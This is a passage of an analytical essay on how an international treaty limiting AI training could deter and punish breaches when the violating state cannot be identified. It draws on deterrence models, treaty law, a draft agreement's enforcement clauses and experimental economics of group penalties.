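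Even if there were no false alarms and a government was certain of the other's guilt, it might need proof to persuade third countries. To cut its rival off from advanced chips, for example, it would depend on the countries that make the chips and the equipment to produce them, and those countries would have heard each government accuse the other.

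## Does better attribution deter more than better detection?

A treaty body with a limited budget could spend it on catching more breaches, reducing false alarms, or identifying which state caused an alarm. The ten-state example from the previous section shows how much each would save. It starts from the same values (f = 0.02, d = 0.5 and g = 1), and only the monitoring changes between rows of the table. The last column gives the chance, with δ at 0.9, that false alarms end the agreement within ten periods even though every state complies.

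| Monitoring among ten states | Loss per state | Lowest workable δ | Chance that the agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous alarms | 0.457 | 0.82 | 63% |
| Anonymous alarms that never miss a breach | 0.224 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Anonymous alarms, a tenth as many false ones | 0.041 | 0.68 | 5% |
| Alarms that name the state | 0.042 | 0.68 | None |
| Alarms that name the state and never miss a breach | 0.020 | 0.51 | None |

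Perfect detection halves the loss, because the punishment can be about half as heavy when every breach raises an alarm. But false alarms are as frequent as before. Attribution doesn't change the number of alarms, but it spares nine out of ten states from punishment.

Perfect anonymous detection would halve the loss in a treaty of any size, while attribution would divide it by roughly the number of states. With two states, they therefore reduce the loss by about the same amount, from 0.084 to 0.041 with perfect detection and to 0.042 with attribution. With three or more states, attribution reduces it more.

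Better detection deters impatient governments more than better attribution does. If every breach were detected, a collective threat would deter ten governments with a discount factor δ as low as 0.61, while attribution at the old detection rate would require a δ of at least 0.68. The difference could matter if leaders expect to leave office within a few years.

### When accuracy can replace attribution

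Cutting the false-alarm rate f tenfold reduces the loss as much as attribution does, because ten states then produce about as many false alarms together as one did before. Better detection cannot reduce the loss that much, because a detection rate d of 0.5 can double only once. Doubling d has nearly the same effect on the loss as halving f (0.224 and 0.214), but f can keep falling after that.

Ruling out false alarms can realistically substitute for better attribution when investigators can explain an alarm more easily than they can trace it to a state, as when a fire has destroyed the missing chips. With ten states, an inquiry that cleared nine in ten false alarms and never cleared a real breach would deter as much as naming the violator every time. An inquiry could plausibly be that accurate if a register listed each chip by serial number. This is much less likely when the alarm is about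 a surprisingly capable model, because the innocent explanation is a better algorithm that the developer wants to keep secret.

Even weak attribution helps, as it did with the quota transfers. Suppose investigators name one state after every alarm, picking one of the ten at random if the alarm is false and naming the violator with some probability if the breach is real. If that probability is 10 per cent, they are only guessing, and the loss is 0.457, the same as under collective punishment. At 17 per cent the loss is as low as with perfect anonymous detection, and at 50 per cent it is 0.067. But at 17 per cent the penalty has to be about twelve times the gain from a breach, and only governments with a δ of at least 0.94 would accept it rather than leave.

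Neither accuracy nor attribution helps much if monitors rarely notice a breach. If d falls to 0.05, perhaps because violators use hidden sites, a treaty with perfect attribution still loses 0.667 and needs a δ of 0.99. Below a detection rate of 4 per cent, no penalty works even with perfect attribution. With anonymous alarms among ten states, the minimum is 24 per cent, so attribution lets a treaty survive with much poorer detection.

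### How one aggressor covers for the others

These figures treat each state's decision separately. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that when a punisher has to judge who is guilty, each potential violator's behaviour also depends on how suspicious the others look. The paper was written with cyberattacks in mind. American authorities concluded, for example, that Russia's military intelligence agency attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang through North Korean internet addresses so that North Korea would be blamed.

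In their model, one defender faces n potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows its gain from attacking, x. Retaliation lowers its payoff by 1. The defender sees a signal that may be a false alarm, miss an attack, or point to the wrong attacker, and then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The defender gains y, which is less than 1, from retaliating against the guilty attacker, and loses 1 − y from retaliating against an innocent one. It would always rather avoid an attack than suffer one and punish it.

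The two sides follow simple rules:

- An attacker attacks if x is greater than R₁ − R₀, where R₁ is its risk of retaliation if it attacks and R₀ its risk if it does not.
- The defender retaliates against an attacker if y is greater than 1 − β, where β is the probability, given the signal, that this attacker is guilty. If y is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

Because β depends on how likely each suspect is to have attacked, one attacker's conduct changes another's risk of retaliation. Suppose there are two potential attackers, A and B, no false alarms, and a signal that points to A in three quarters of A's attacks and one quarter of B's. If both attack equally often, a signal pointing to A means that A is guilty with probability 75 per cent. If B begins to attack three times as often as A, that probability falls to 50 per cent. A defender that needs to be 60 per cent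 sure will then stop retaliating against A, although A's own conduct has not changed, and A can attack with less risk.

Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. This does not escalate until everyone attacks, because suspicion depends on how often attackers strike relative to one another. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before and face at least as much retaliation. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, whereas in many models of crime waves high and low crime can both persist.

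The same logic makes some states attractive to impersonate. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker that can imitate others prefers to imitate aggressive states and states whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. The defender believes a signal that points to such a state, so the impostor runs little risk. Under an AI limit, a state that had already cheated, or whose chips carried a distinctive mark, would be a natural choice for anyone planting evidence.

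### Improvements that help and improvements that backfire

Baliga and colleagues identify four changes in the evidence that never weaken deterrence:

- The defender detects attacks that it used to miss and always identifies the attacker correctly.
- It raises fewer false alarms.
- It detects more attacks of every kind, while its ability to identify the attackers stays the same.
- It stops noticing attacks that it could never attribute well enough to retaliate against.

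Better detection can weaken deterrence when the defender cannot tell who launched the additional attacks it detects. Those attacks are mixed in with attacks by others and cast doubt on signals that would otherwise justify retaliation. In 1998, American investigators traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga and colleagues argue that if such episodes made Washington hesitate to retaliate for real Iraqi attacks, it would deter Iraq better by not detecting the teenagers at all.

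Detecting more attacks can do harm if the attackers are hard to identify. Baliga and colleagues give an invented example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the attackers. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. Every Israeli attack it detects looks Israeli. Half the Saudi attacks it detects also look Israeli, and the other half are unmistakably Saudi. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent, so an attack that looks Israeli has a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, and Iran retaliates.

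Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. At the old attack rates, an attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38 per cent chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. The chance that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli then falls to 62 per cent because of the extra Saudi attacks. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity. Although Iran now detects more attacks than before, it no longer deters any.

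A monitoring system for AI limits could fail in a similar way. If better satellite images revealed many more undeclared data centres in a country that rents computers to foreigners, other governments might doubt that the country was responsible for any of them. They might then overlook sites that it had built for itself.

Better evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. In another example, the United States sees attacks that appear to come from North Korean servers, some of them false alarms, and retaliates two thirds of the time. North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of the attacks. The United States always retaliates when the code is present. When the code is missing, the United States is less sure that North Korea attacked and retaliates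 only a third of the time, so North Korea's attacks rise to a third of its opportunities. If each attack does enough harm, the better evidence leaves the United States worse off.

All these results assume that the attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A defender that secretly improved its evidence could only gain. The parties to a treaty could hardly do that, because they would have to agree on the monitoring system.

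### What changes if the response is fixed in advance

The harm in both examples arises because the defender decides how to respond to each case after the event. Baliga and colleagues prove that if the defender can commit to a response policy beforehand, no attacker attacks more often than it would otherwise, and each faces more retaliation after at least one kind of signal.

A defender that commits to a retaliation policy in advance can deter more attacks by retaliating more after clear signals and less after ambiguous ones. In one example with a single attacker, the defender may see an ambiguous signal or a clear one. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker always attacks. With commitment, the defender retaliates three quarters of the time after the clear signal and never after the ambiguous one, which deters the attacker unless its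 gain is large. As attacks become rarer, a larger share of the ambiguous signals are false alarms, so retaliating after them would mostly hurt an innocent party. Baliga gives similar advice in Kellogg Insight's account of the research, *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), where he recommends reacting very strongly once the standard of proof is met and holding back when the evidence is noisy.

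Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed in 2010 that governments should answer for every cyberattack launched from their territory. A similar rule for AI would make the host state answer for an oversized training run on rented computers. Baliga and colleagues object that the location of a server reveals little about who used it. If a treaty punished hosts harshly based on location, it would punish innocent ones more and more often as deterrence improved. They also advise against concentrating on the most aggressive adversaries, because a threat is most effective against those whose attacks are easy to attribute or who are already close to being deterred.

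Adding a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence in the model, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use it instead of the stronger one. Parties that add a light penalty for doubtful cases would therefore have to agree on when it may not replace the heavy one.

Announcing a capability is a weaker step than committing to use it. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, model a defender that can send noisy signals about how strongly it could retaliate. In some equilibria the signals deter the attacker, but in another the defender benefits by luring the attacker into attacking more, so an adversary has some reason to doubt such signals.

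### From one defender to a treaty

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, attackers have no stake in each other's restraint, so a Saudi attack matters to Israel only because it gives Israel cover. Parties to an AI limit would lose if another party raced, so a state that saw a rival grow bolder would have two reasons to cheat: it would attract less suspicion, and it would fear falling behind. Cheating would probably spread more than in the model, and it might not stop. The model has a single equilibrium, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a general race is always an equilibrium, even when restraint is one too, and a loss of confidence could tip the parties into a race.

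The model also assumes that a single party retaliates and that it benefits from hitting the right target. Under a treaty, several governments would have to act together, and each would gain if the others bore the cost of an export ban. The model's defender can retaliate against several suspects at once but cannot end an agreement from which they all benefit, so the model does not cover collective punishment in the sense used here. Baliga and colleagues mention a version in which every player can both attack and be attacked. They suggest that retaliation against the wrong party might then spread through the group, or that uncertainty might stop it from spreading, but they leave the question open.

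A treaty could do better than their defender in one respect, because the parties can write down which readings lead to which penalty before any alarm sounds, as in the quota transfers described earlier. If they keep to the rule, a state cannot escape punishment because a neighbour looks more suspicious, since the penalty depends on the reading and not on anyone's opinion of the suspects. The parties can also ignore a new kind of evidence until they have agreed how to use it. The results on backfiring therefore apply mainly to treaties that leave each response to a vote, where governments would weigh the evidence afresh each time and become less willing to punish as soon as a second suspect looked plausible.

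### When a breach cannot be undone

The figures so far also assume that a penalty still hurts when it arrives. That may be false if one secret training run can bring a lasting lead. Suppose a hidden project needs three years to succeed, after which its owner is too powerful to punish. Each year, monitors have a chance d of noticing it, and after an alarm the other states need time to identify the violator before they can act. The table gives the chance that they act before the project succeeds, ignoring false alarms.

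| Time needed to name the violator | d = 0.5 | d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the parties respond to an anonymous alarm | 88% | 14% |
| One year | 75% | 10% |
| Two years | 50% | 5% |
| Three years | 0% | 0% |

Better detection helps more here than faster attribution. With d at 0.05, removing a two-year investigation raises the chance of acting in time from 5 to 14 per cent. Keeping the investigation but increasing d to 0.5 raises it to 50 per cent. A state that expects a 14 per cent chance of failure will go ahead unless it would lose about six times as much from failure as it would gain from success. If the chance of failure is 88 per cent, a penalty equal to a seventh of the gain is enough to deter it.

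To stop a run in time, the other states also need to know where it is more than who is behind it. Inspectors who know which building to visit can halt the computers and work out later whether the host, a tenant or a rogue company was responsible. If they know only that a certain government is behind the run, they may not be able to find the computers.

An early alarm is better still. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed, one of the less likely hiding places for a data centre. It finds that the best time to detect one there is before it operates, by monitoring the few manufacturers of suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Once it is running, its heat would probably reveal it only in very shallow or calm water. An alarm during construction leaves the whole training period for a response, and the manufacturer's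 order records may also show who the customer is.

### How quickly could a secret project pay off?

If a project takes many years, the parties have time to investigate, and attribution regains most of its value. Estimates of how long a project would take differ. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers the fast case, in which AI systems take over AI research and produce extremely powerful successors within a few months. A developer in that position might well want to keep the project secret. The essay also lists reasons why secrecy could fail: foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, employees might leak, and the computers and their power supply would be hard to hide.

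The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has made the most detailed recent estimates of how much compute a covert project could obtain. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group proposed Plan A, an international agreement that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, its project could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quotes this estimate under *additional research for plan a*. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by one of the plan's authors, puts the median at about 0.5 per cent and supposes that a covert American project could obtain a similar share.

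Half a per cent of the chips in existence at the end of 2025 would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be hard to hide, though nobody could rule it out with full confidence. Their rough upper bound for the largest hidden cluster is around a million chips, the number they expect to remain untraced after further accounting. As the world's stock of chips grows, monitors have to account for a larger share of it to rule out a hidden cluster of the same size.

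Such a project would be far smaller than the open ones. Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with them, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. But it would not have to discover everything itself. Under Plan A, most training methods would be published so that outsiders could check them, and Kokotajlo estimates that covert projects could then use 38 per cent of all progress. If auditors instead worked in isolation and released almost nothing, the figure would be 7 per cent, but the wider world would learn nothing useful about safety. The openness that makes an agreement easier to check could therefore leave the parties less time to catch a violator.

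The group is much more worried about covert projects if an agreement begins when AI systems are already speeding up AI research, because a project with a small stock of chips could then achieve much more in a few months.

Even so, the co-author thinks a covert project is a smaller danger than breakdown of the agreement. The co-author gives about a 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act, and cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50 per cent chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years. Both numbers are personal judgements, and the group admits to large uncertainty about covert projects, but the estimates still help in choosing between kinds of monitoring. Earlier detection reduces the risk of being overtaken, while fewer false alarms and better attribution reduce the risk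 of breakdown. In the ten-state example, anonymous alarms alone create a 63 per cent risk of breakdown over ten periods, even though every state complies.

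## What penalties are available when the violator is unknown?

Earlier alarms and better evidence deter a breach only if the violator expects a response it wants to avoid. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in *After Detection* (1961) about the nuclear test ban then under discussion. He thought negotiators worried too much about how to catch a cheat and too little about how to respond. He argued that a government certain it would be caught would still cheat if it expected to deflect or withstand the reaction.

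*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) discusses four possible consequences of a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001), Iklé expected little from world opinion, because its memory is short. He thought sanctions would be hard to sustain, because the injured country would often have larger policies to protect. He also thought restoring the earlier military situation was a poor deterrent, because a cheat would be ahead if it escaped detection and no worse off than without a treaty if caught, a view he summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted the injured countries to be ready to rearm beyond that level,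 although this would cost them more and risk a fiercer competition.

Most of these options are unavailable when the violator is unknown, because the public has nobody to condemn and the injured countries have nobody to confront. Restoration is still possible, since the parties to an AI limit can lift it without knowing who broke it, but Iklé trusted it least of the military responses. He doubted it because he compared the cheat's position with what it would have been without a treaty. The repeated-game argument compares it with the cheat's position if the treaty had lasted, and a government that values the treaty is worse off when it ends. Iklé's description fits a government that expects to win the race anyway.

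Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements does not cover penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them and penalise violations, and the technical means of checking compliance, but analyse only the technical means. Scher and Thiergart's survey, which lists up to a hundred measures by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, also leaves out enforcement.

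### Whom each response hits

The table sorts seven responses by who bears the burden. The last column gives the main difficulty in using each one against every party at once.

| Response | Who bears the cost | Can the parties aim it at one state? | Difficulty if they apply it to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the limit | All parties, and outsiders if racing is dangerous | No | The violator may already have a head start |
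| Tighter inspection | The states inspected | Yes | States with military secrets pay more than others |
| Temporary pause in large training runs | States whose computers the monitors can see | Yes | A hidden run continues |
| Refusing chip exports | The buyers and the sellers' companies | Yes | States that make their own chips lose little |
| Cutting compute quotas | The states that lose quota | Yes | A state that ignores its quota in secret loses little |
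| Exclusion from shared benefits | The excluded states | Yes, if others can withhold the benefit | States that need the benefit least are hardest to deter |
| Economic sanctions | The target and its trading partners | Yes | The members would have to embargo one another |

Ending the limit is the one response that the parties cannot aim at the violator alone, even when they have proof of who it is. Suppose nine states know that state A broke the limit. They could put a tariff on A's goods alone, but any more capable model they train in reply also changes the balance among themselves, and if the danger is that someone loses control of an AI system, the harm could reach every country. The nine can instead keep the limit and use the other responses on A, but A will then keep racing unless those responses slow it down.

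A general pause stops work in declared data centres, so it hurts a state with a hidden one less than the states that complied. In the five-state example, a pause that hurt every state equally would have to impose a loss on each of 2.26 times the gain from a breach, like any other collective punishment. If the violator avoided 80 per cent of the loss, the other states would each have to lose about 86 times the gain. If it avoided more than 82 per cent, the pause would make cheating more attractive. Lower quotas for everybody would also hurt the violator less, since it has already shown that it will exceed its quota.

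Tighter inspection, by contrast, threatens the violator more than anyone else. Suppose each alarm leads to a close inspection of all five states, and each state loses a tenth of the value of one period's restraint as a result. The inspection proves the violator's guilt half the time and never implicates an innocent state. If the gain from a breach equals the value of one period's restraint, a targeted penalty of 3.6 is enough to deter it. Compliant states then lose only 0.01 per period on average, compared with 0.217 if they punished everyone by ending the limit. But if inspectors find the violator less than about a fifth of the time, a state with a discount factor of 0.9 would leave the agreement rather than accept the necessary penalty.

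The few governments that control the supply of chips could deny exports without the consent of the rest. Sanctions need more willing partners. Roberts observes that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, took little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian members took little interest in doing the same with Iraq. He adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in a penalty. They would have even more to dispute if the violator were unknown.

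### Enforcement in the 2025 draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, spell out a response in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus.

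Most of the procedure presupposes a suspect:

- A state that suspects another notifies it, and the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
- If that does not settle the matter, the Council can help to resolve it. The complaining state may ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours once the Council has approved. The inspectors need the approval of both governments, and no state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
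- If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft treats them as a last resort. Unless the case is urgent, trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. Any party may act if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. It must publish a statement naming the activities and assets it is targeting, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

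Two provisions could work without a suspect state. A challenge inspection begins with a site, so inspectors can visit a building before anyone knows who rents it. The technical body's director can also tighten the limits for every state by changing the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. These emergency changes last 30 days unless the Council approves them, and either Council member can veto them. If several thousand chips were missing, the director could extend monitoring to clusters below the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. This would keep the limit in place, though monitoring would be somewhat more intrusive for every state.

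Under the consensus rule, either of the two states with the most capable AI industries could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself, although blocking an inspection would arouse suspicion. To enforce the limits against a Council member, the draft therefore relies largely on independent intelligence and the threat of unilateral Protective Actions. A strike requires only a location, so the draft can punish a breach even when the violator is unknown, but the strike hits the host state, which may have had no part in the breach. Scher and colleagues ask the parties to agree in advance not to treat such actions as aggression, but a government might not keep that promise after its data centre was bombed because of a foreign tenant.

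No clause in the draft suspends the limit for everybody after an untraced breach. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions after leaving. Because withdrawal does not let states race lawfully, it cannot serve as the collective punishment that repeated-game theory describes. This fits the belief behind the draft, since governments that expected a race to kill everyone would have little reason to carry out a threat to resume it, and their rivals would know this. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

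They also describe stronger measures that the draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chip clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep running, or countries could move their main AI facilities to third states that could confiscate them. Regular approval would work best when the violator is unknown, because the parties could withhold it from one state or from all of them without anyone starting to race. It would still not stop chips that can run without approval, which a violator would choose for a hidden site.

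### Escalation before any finding of guilt

Baker and colleagues suggest a sequence of responses to evidence that is suggestive but inconclusive. The first step is a request for clarification, for which they recommend a standing consultative commission like those used in arms control. The next is a focused investigation, in which inspectors check more of a state's chips, staff or workloads than they could check routinely. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it makes a nuclear facility redo its inventory of nuclear material. This is slow and expensive, and the expense gives states a reason to keep their records in order.

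If doubts remain, the two sides can agree on more intrusive checks. If compliance tests normally report only whether a state has passed, to protect its secrets, they could be changed to reveal more. Human inspectors could read declarations previously read only by programs. In extreme cases, the investigators could demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI computers while they work. Baker and colleagues note that this would rule out a continuing violation only on declared computers and might be very costly.

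The last step is to impose a penalty in part or with some probability, which is meant to stop a state from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. If the penalty harms everyone, Pearce's argument against mild punishment favours imposing it in full with some probability rather than in part.

Baker and colleagues wrote these steps for a single state under suspicion. Ten suspects can all receive a request for clarification at once, and ten focused investigations are feasible if alarms are rare. Switching off the computers of all ten would be far harder to justify. If those states held most of the world's AI chips, the pause would also interrupt hospitals, banks and other users uninvolved in the breach.

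### What treaty law permits

Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) governs what parties may do after a material breach, which includes the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. In a treaty between two states, a breach by one entitles the other to suspend or end the treaty. With more parties there are three possibilities:

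- The other parties can unanimously suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and the violator or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party except the violator can suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if a breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others.

It is hard to establish that the other parties agree unanimously when nobody knows which party to leave out. All ten states could agree to suspend the limit, since the convention lets the parties suspend a treaty by common consent, but the violator would then have a vote. Suspending the limit towards the violator alone requires knowing which state that is. It would also mean little for an AI limit, because no state can keep to a training cap towards nine countries and exceed it towards the tenth.

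That leaves the rule for breaches that change every party's position. This rule suits disarmament treaties and would probably suit a compute limit. A state that invokes it need not say who committed the breach, only that it was another party. The other parties cannot check this claim. State A could secretly exceed the limit, wait for the breach to be detected and then announce that another party's breach had released it from its obligations. Under the convention, a state should also notify the others and wait at least three months before it acts, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the two must look for a peaceful settlement.

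Penalties outside the treaty are subject to a stricter rule. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending an unrelated agreement, that international law permits in response to another state's wrong. Under Article 49 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, an injured state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to induce it to meet its obligations. A state that misjudges who is responsible itself breaks international law. Freezing the assets of ten governments to reach one violator would therefore be unlawful towards the other nine.

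A government can still take unfriendly steps that break no obligation. It can stop sharing research, cancel a summit or refuse to sell chips, unless a trade agreement requires it to sell them. The rules on countermeasures do not cover these steps, so the government does not have to identify the violator first. These steps are the lawful way to act on suspicion, and states that control a scarce supply have more of them available.

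Parties can also withdraw from the agreement. Scher and colleagues compare existing withdrawal clauses, which require 90 days' notice in the Chemical Weapons Convention and a year in the Outer Space Treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the draft AI agreement, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. An untraced breach could be such an event, and the state would not have to show who committed it. Withdrawal still punishes innocent parties along with the violator, and the violator can use the same clause.

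The most useful option is for the parties to write their own rules on breach into the treaty. Article 60 does not override a treaty's own provisions on breach, and the 2001 articles do not override special rules that states have agreed on. A treaty could provide that if a chip count falls short by more than a certain number, every member's quota is reduced for a year. Each state would have consented to this reduction when it joined. The quota transfers described earlier could rest on the same kind of clause.

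### Penalties for a whole group

Economists have studied group penalties for teams of workers and for polluters whose individual emissions nobody can measure. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows why team members cannot prevent free-riding merely by dividing up their joint output.

Suppose ten states each give up 1 by observing a limit, and each adds 3 to a common benefit that all ten share equally. If all comply, each receives 3. A state that breaks the limit saves 1 and loses only 0.3, its share of the missing 3, so every state is tempted. To remove the temptation, each state's share must fall by at least 1 when the total drops from 30 to 27. Because nobody knows which state was responsible, all ten shares must fall, by at least 10 altogether. The benefit has fallen by only 3, so at least 7 more must be taken from the group. Holmström proposed paying members in full only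 if the total reaches its target, and otherwise letting an outsider keep what is withheld. He thought this might help explain why firms have owners who do not work in the team.

A treaty could copy this with deposits. Each state would pay into a fund, and after an alarm the fund would give a fixed part of every deposit to a recipient outside the agreement, such as a programme for countries without AI industries. In the five-state example, that part would have to be worth 2.26g, where g is again the gain from a breach. Compliant states would lose as much on average as they do when they threaten to end the agreement, but the limit would stay in force after an alarm, no state would have to race, and the recipient would benefit from the money. As with quota transfers to a third state, the recipient would oppose forgiveness.

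Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that such an outsider profits when the team fails and may bribe a member to make it fail. With five states, a breach would raise the outsider's expected income by 5g. The deposits are just large enough to make a breach unprofitable for a state acting alone, so a small bribe would make it profitable. Dividing the forfeited deposits among many recipients would make such a bribe harder to arrange.

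In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, Kathleen Segerson (1988) considered a regulator who can measure the pollution in a lake but not how much each farm contributes. She proposed charging every farm according to the total. If the total exceeds a target, each farm pays for all the damage the excess causes, not just a share. If the total falls below the target, each farm receives a payment calculated in the same way. A farm that pollutes a little more therefore raises its own bill by the full amount of the extra damage, although its neighbours' bills rise too. The regulator can also impose a fixed fine when the total exceeds the target, alone or together with the charge.

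For missing chips, the target would be the number that normally goes missing through errors, say 2,000 a year among ten states. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about 500,000 dollars in 2025, or 31,250 dollars each. Suppose each state paid that sum for every missing chip above 2,000 and received it for every chip below. If errors pushed the count to 2,800 one year, each state would pay 25 million dollars. If only 1,200 chips went missing, each would receive the same amount. Compliant states would pay nothing on average over time, so the charge avoids the loss that usually comes with collective punishment.

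It does so by relying on an outside fund to absorb the swings in payments, which could be large. If a chip in a secret project were worth a hundred times its price to the violator, the charge per chip would have to be a hundred times the price, and the same errors would change each state's payment by 2.5 billion dollars. Innocent members of a group with one determined violator would face ruinous bills. Because the scheme pays the ten governments when totals are low, they would also have a reason to hide losses together. Finally, the scheme needs a quantity to charge for, such as a chip count, so it would not work when the evidence is a surprisingly capable model.

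### Fining one member at random

A lottery can keep the money inside the group. After an alarm, the parties draw one state at random, fine it and divide the fine among the others. This does not punish a state that cares only about its average gain. With ten members and a fine of 90, each state has a one in ten chance of losing 90 and a nine in ten chance of gaining 10, so its average gain is zero.

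Eric Rasmusen's *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (1987) showed that such a lottery can work if the members dislike risk. Take a state with wealth of 100 whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its wealth. It would give up about 4.8 to avoid the draw, so the lottery deters a breach as effectively as a collective fine of 4.8 on each of the ten states. The lottery destroys less money than the collective fine, but a false alarm hurts compliant states just as much because they also bear the risk.

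Choosing one member by lot to pay the fine has one practical advantage over fining all of them. All the members want to forgive a collective fine, but if one of ten is drawn, the other nine want the fine paid. The member drawn is probably innocent, however, and without its prior consent the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility would give the others no right to take the money.

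### Group penalties in the laboratory

*Productivity Under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1997) offers some experimental evidence on how people respond. Participants worked in teams of six. Each chose an effort from 0 to 100, and the team's output also depended on chance. The best effort for the team was 75 each, but with equal sharing a self-interested member would choose 12.5, as Holmström's analysis implies. Nalbantian and Schotter compared equal sharing with group targets, contests between teams and individual monitoring. Contests did better than targets. Monitoring could produce high effort, but only when inspection was likely, which made it costly. A team's performance also depended on its experience under earlier rules.

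A group target has two stable outcomes, which may partly explain why it performed worse. If a member expects the others to do their part, its own effort decides whether everyone gets paid, but if it expects them to fall short, its effort is wasted. An AI limit could fail in the same way if states lost confidence in each other's compliance. An alternative, modeled on contests, is to have two blocs of states compete for a prize that goes to the bloc with the cleaner records.

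*Efficiency of Nonpoint Source Pollution Instruments* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2005) reports the experiment that most closely matches Segerson's proposal. Its polluters also suffered from the pollution, much as states in an AI race would suffer from one another's racing. A tax on each polluter's own inputs and a charge on excess total pollution were both very efficient and reliable, and a group fine was fairly efficient. A version of the charge that also paid polluters when total pollution was low left them worse off than no policy, and its results varied widely. This is an argument against including such payments in a treaty, even though they would keep compliant states from losing money on average. The charge performed well without them, but compliant states would then never recover the money they lost to false alarms.

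Fatas, Morales and Ubeda (2010), in *Blind Justice*, tested exclusion from shared benefits. Team members chose their effort unobserved, and each then received a share of the common profit with a probability equal to the fraction of its potential that the team had achieved. If a team achieved 80 per cent, each member had a 20 per cent chance of receiving nothing. Every member faced the same odds regardless of individual effort, yet effort was higher than without the draw. Extra effort raises both the profit and the chance of sharing in it, so it pays up to twice as much as it would without the draw when the others contribute fully, and almost nothing when nobody does. The rule therefore strengthens existing cooperation but does little to start it.

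Most participants in such experiments are students, though Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, also recruited managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, whose job includes pollution control. Unlike either group, governments can refuse to pay a fine, and this difference matters more than experience. Laboratory participants cannot refuse because the experimenter deducts the fine from their final payment. A treaty body could do the same only with money, chips or quotas that it already held when the breach was detected.

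## What have states done when a treaty breach had no known author?

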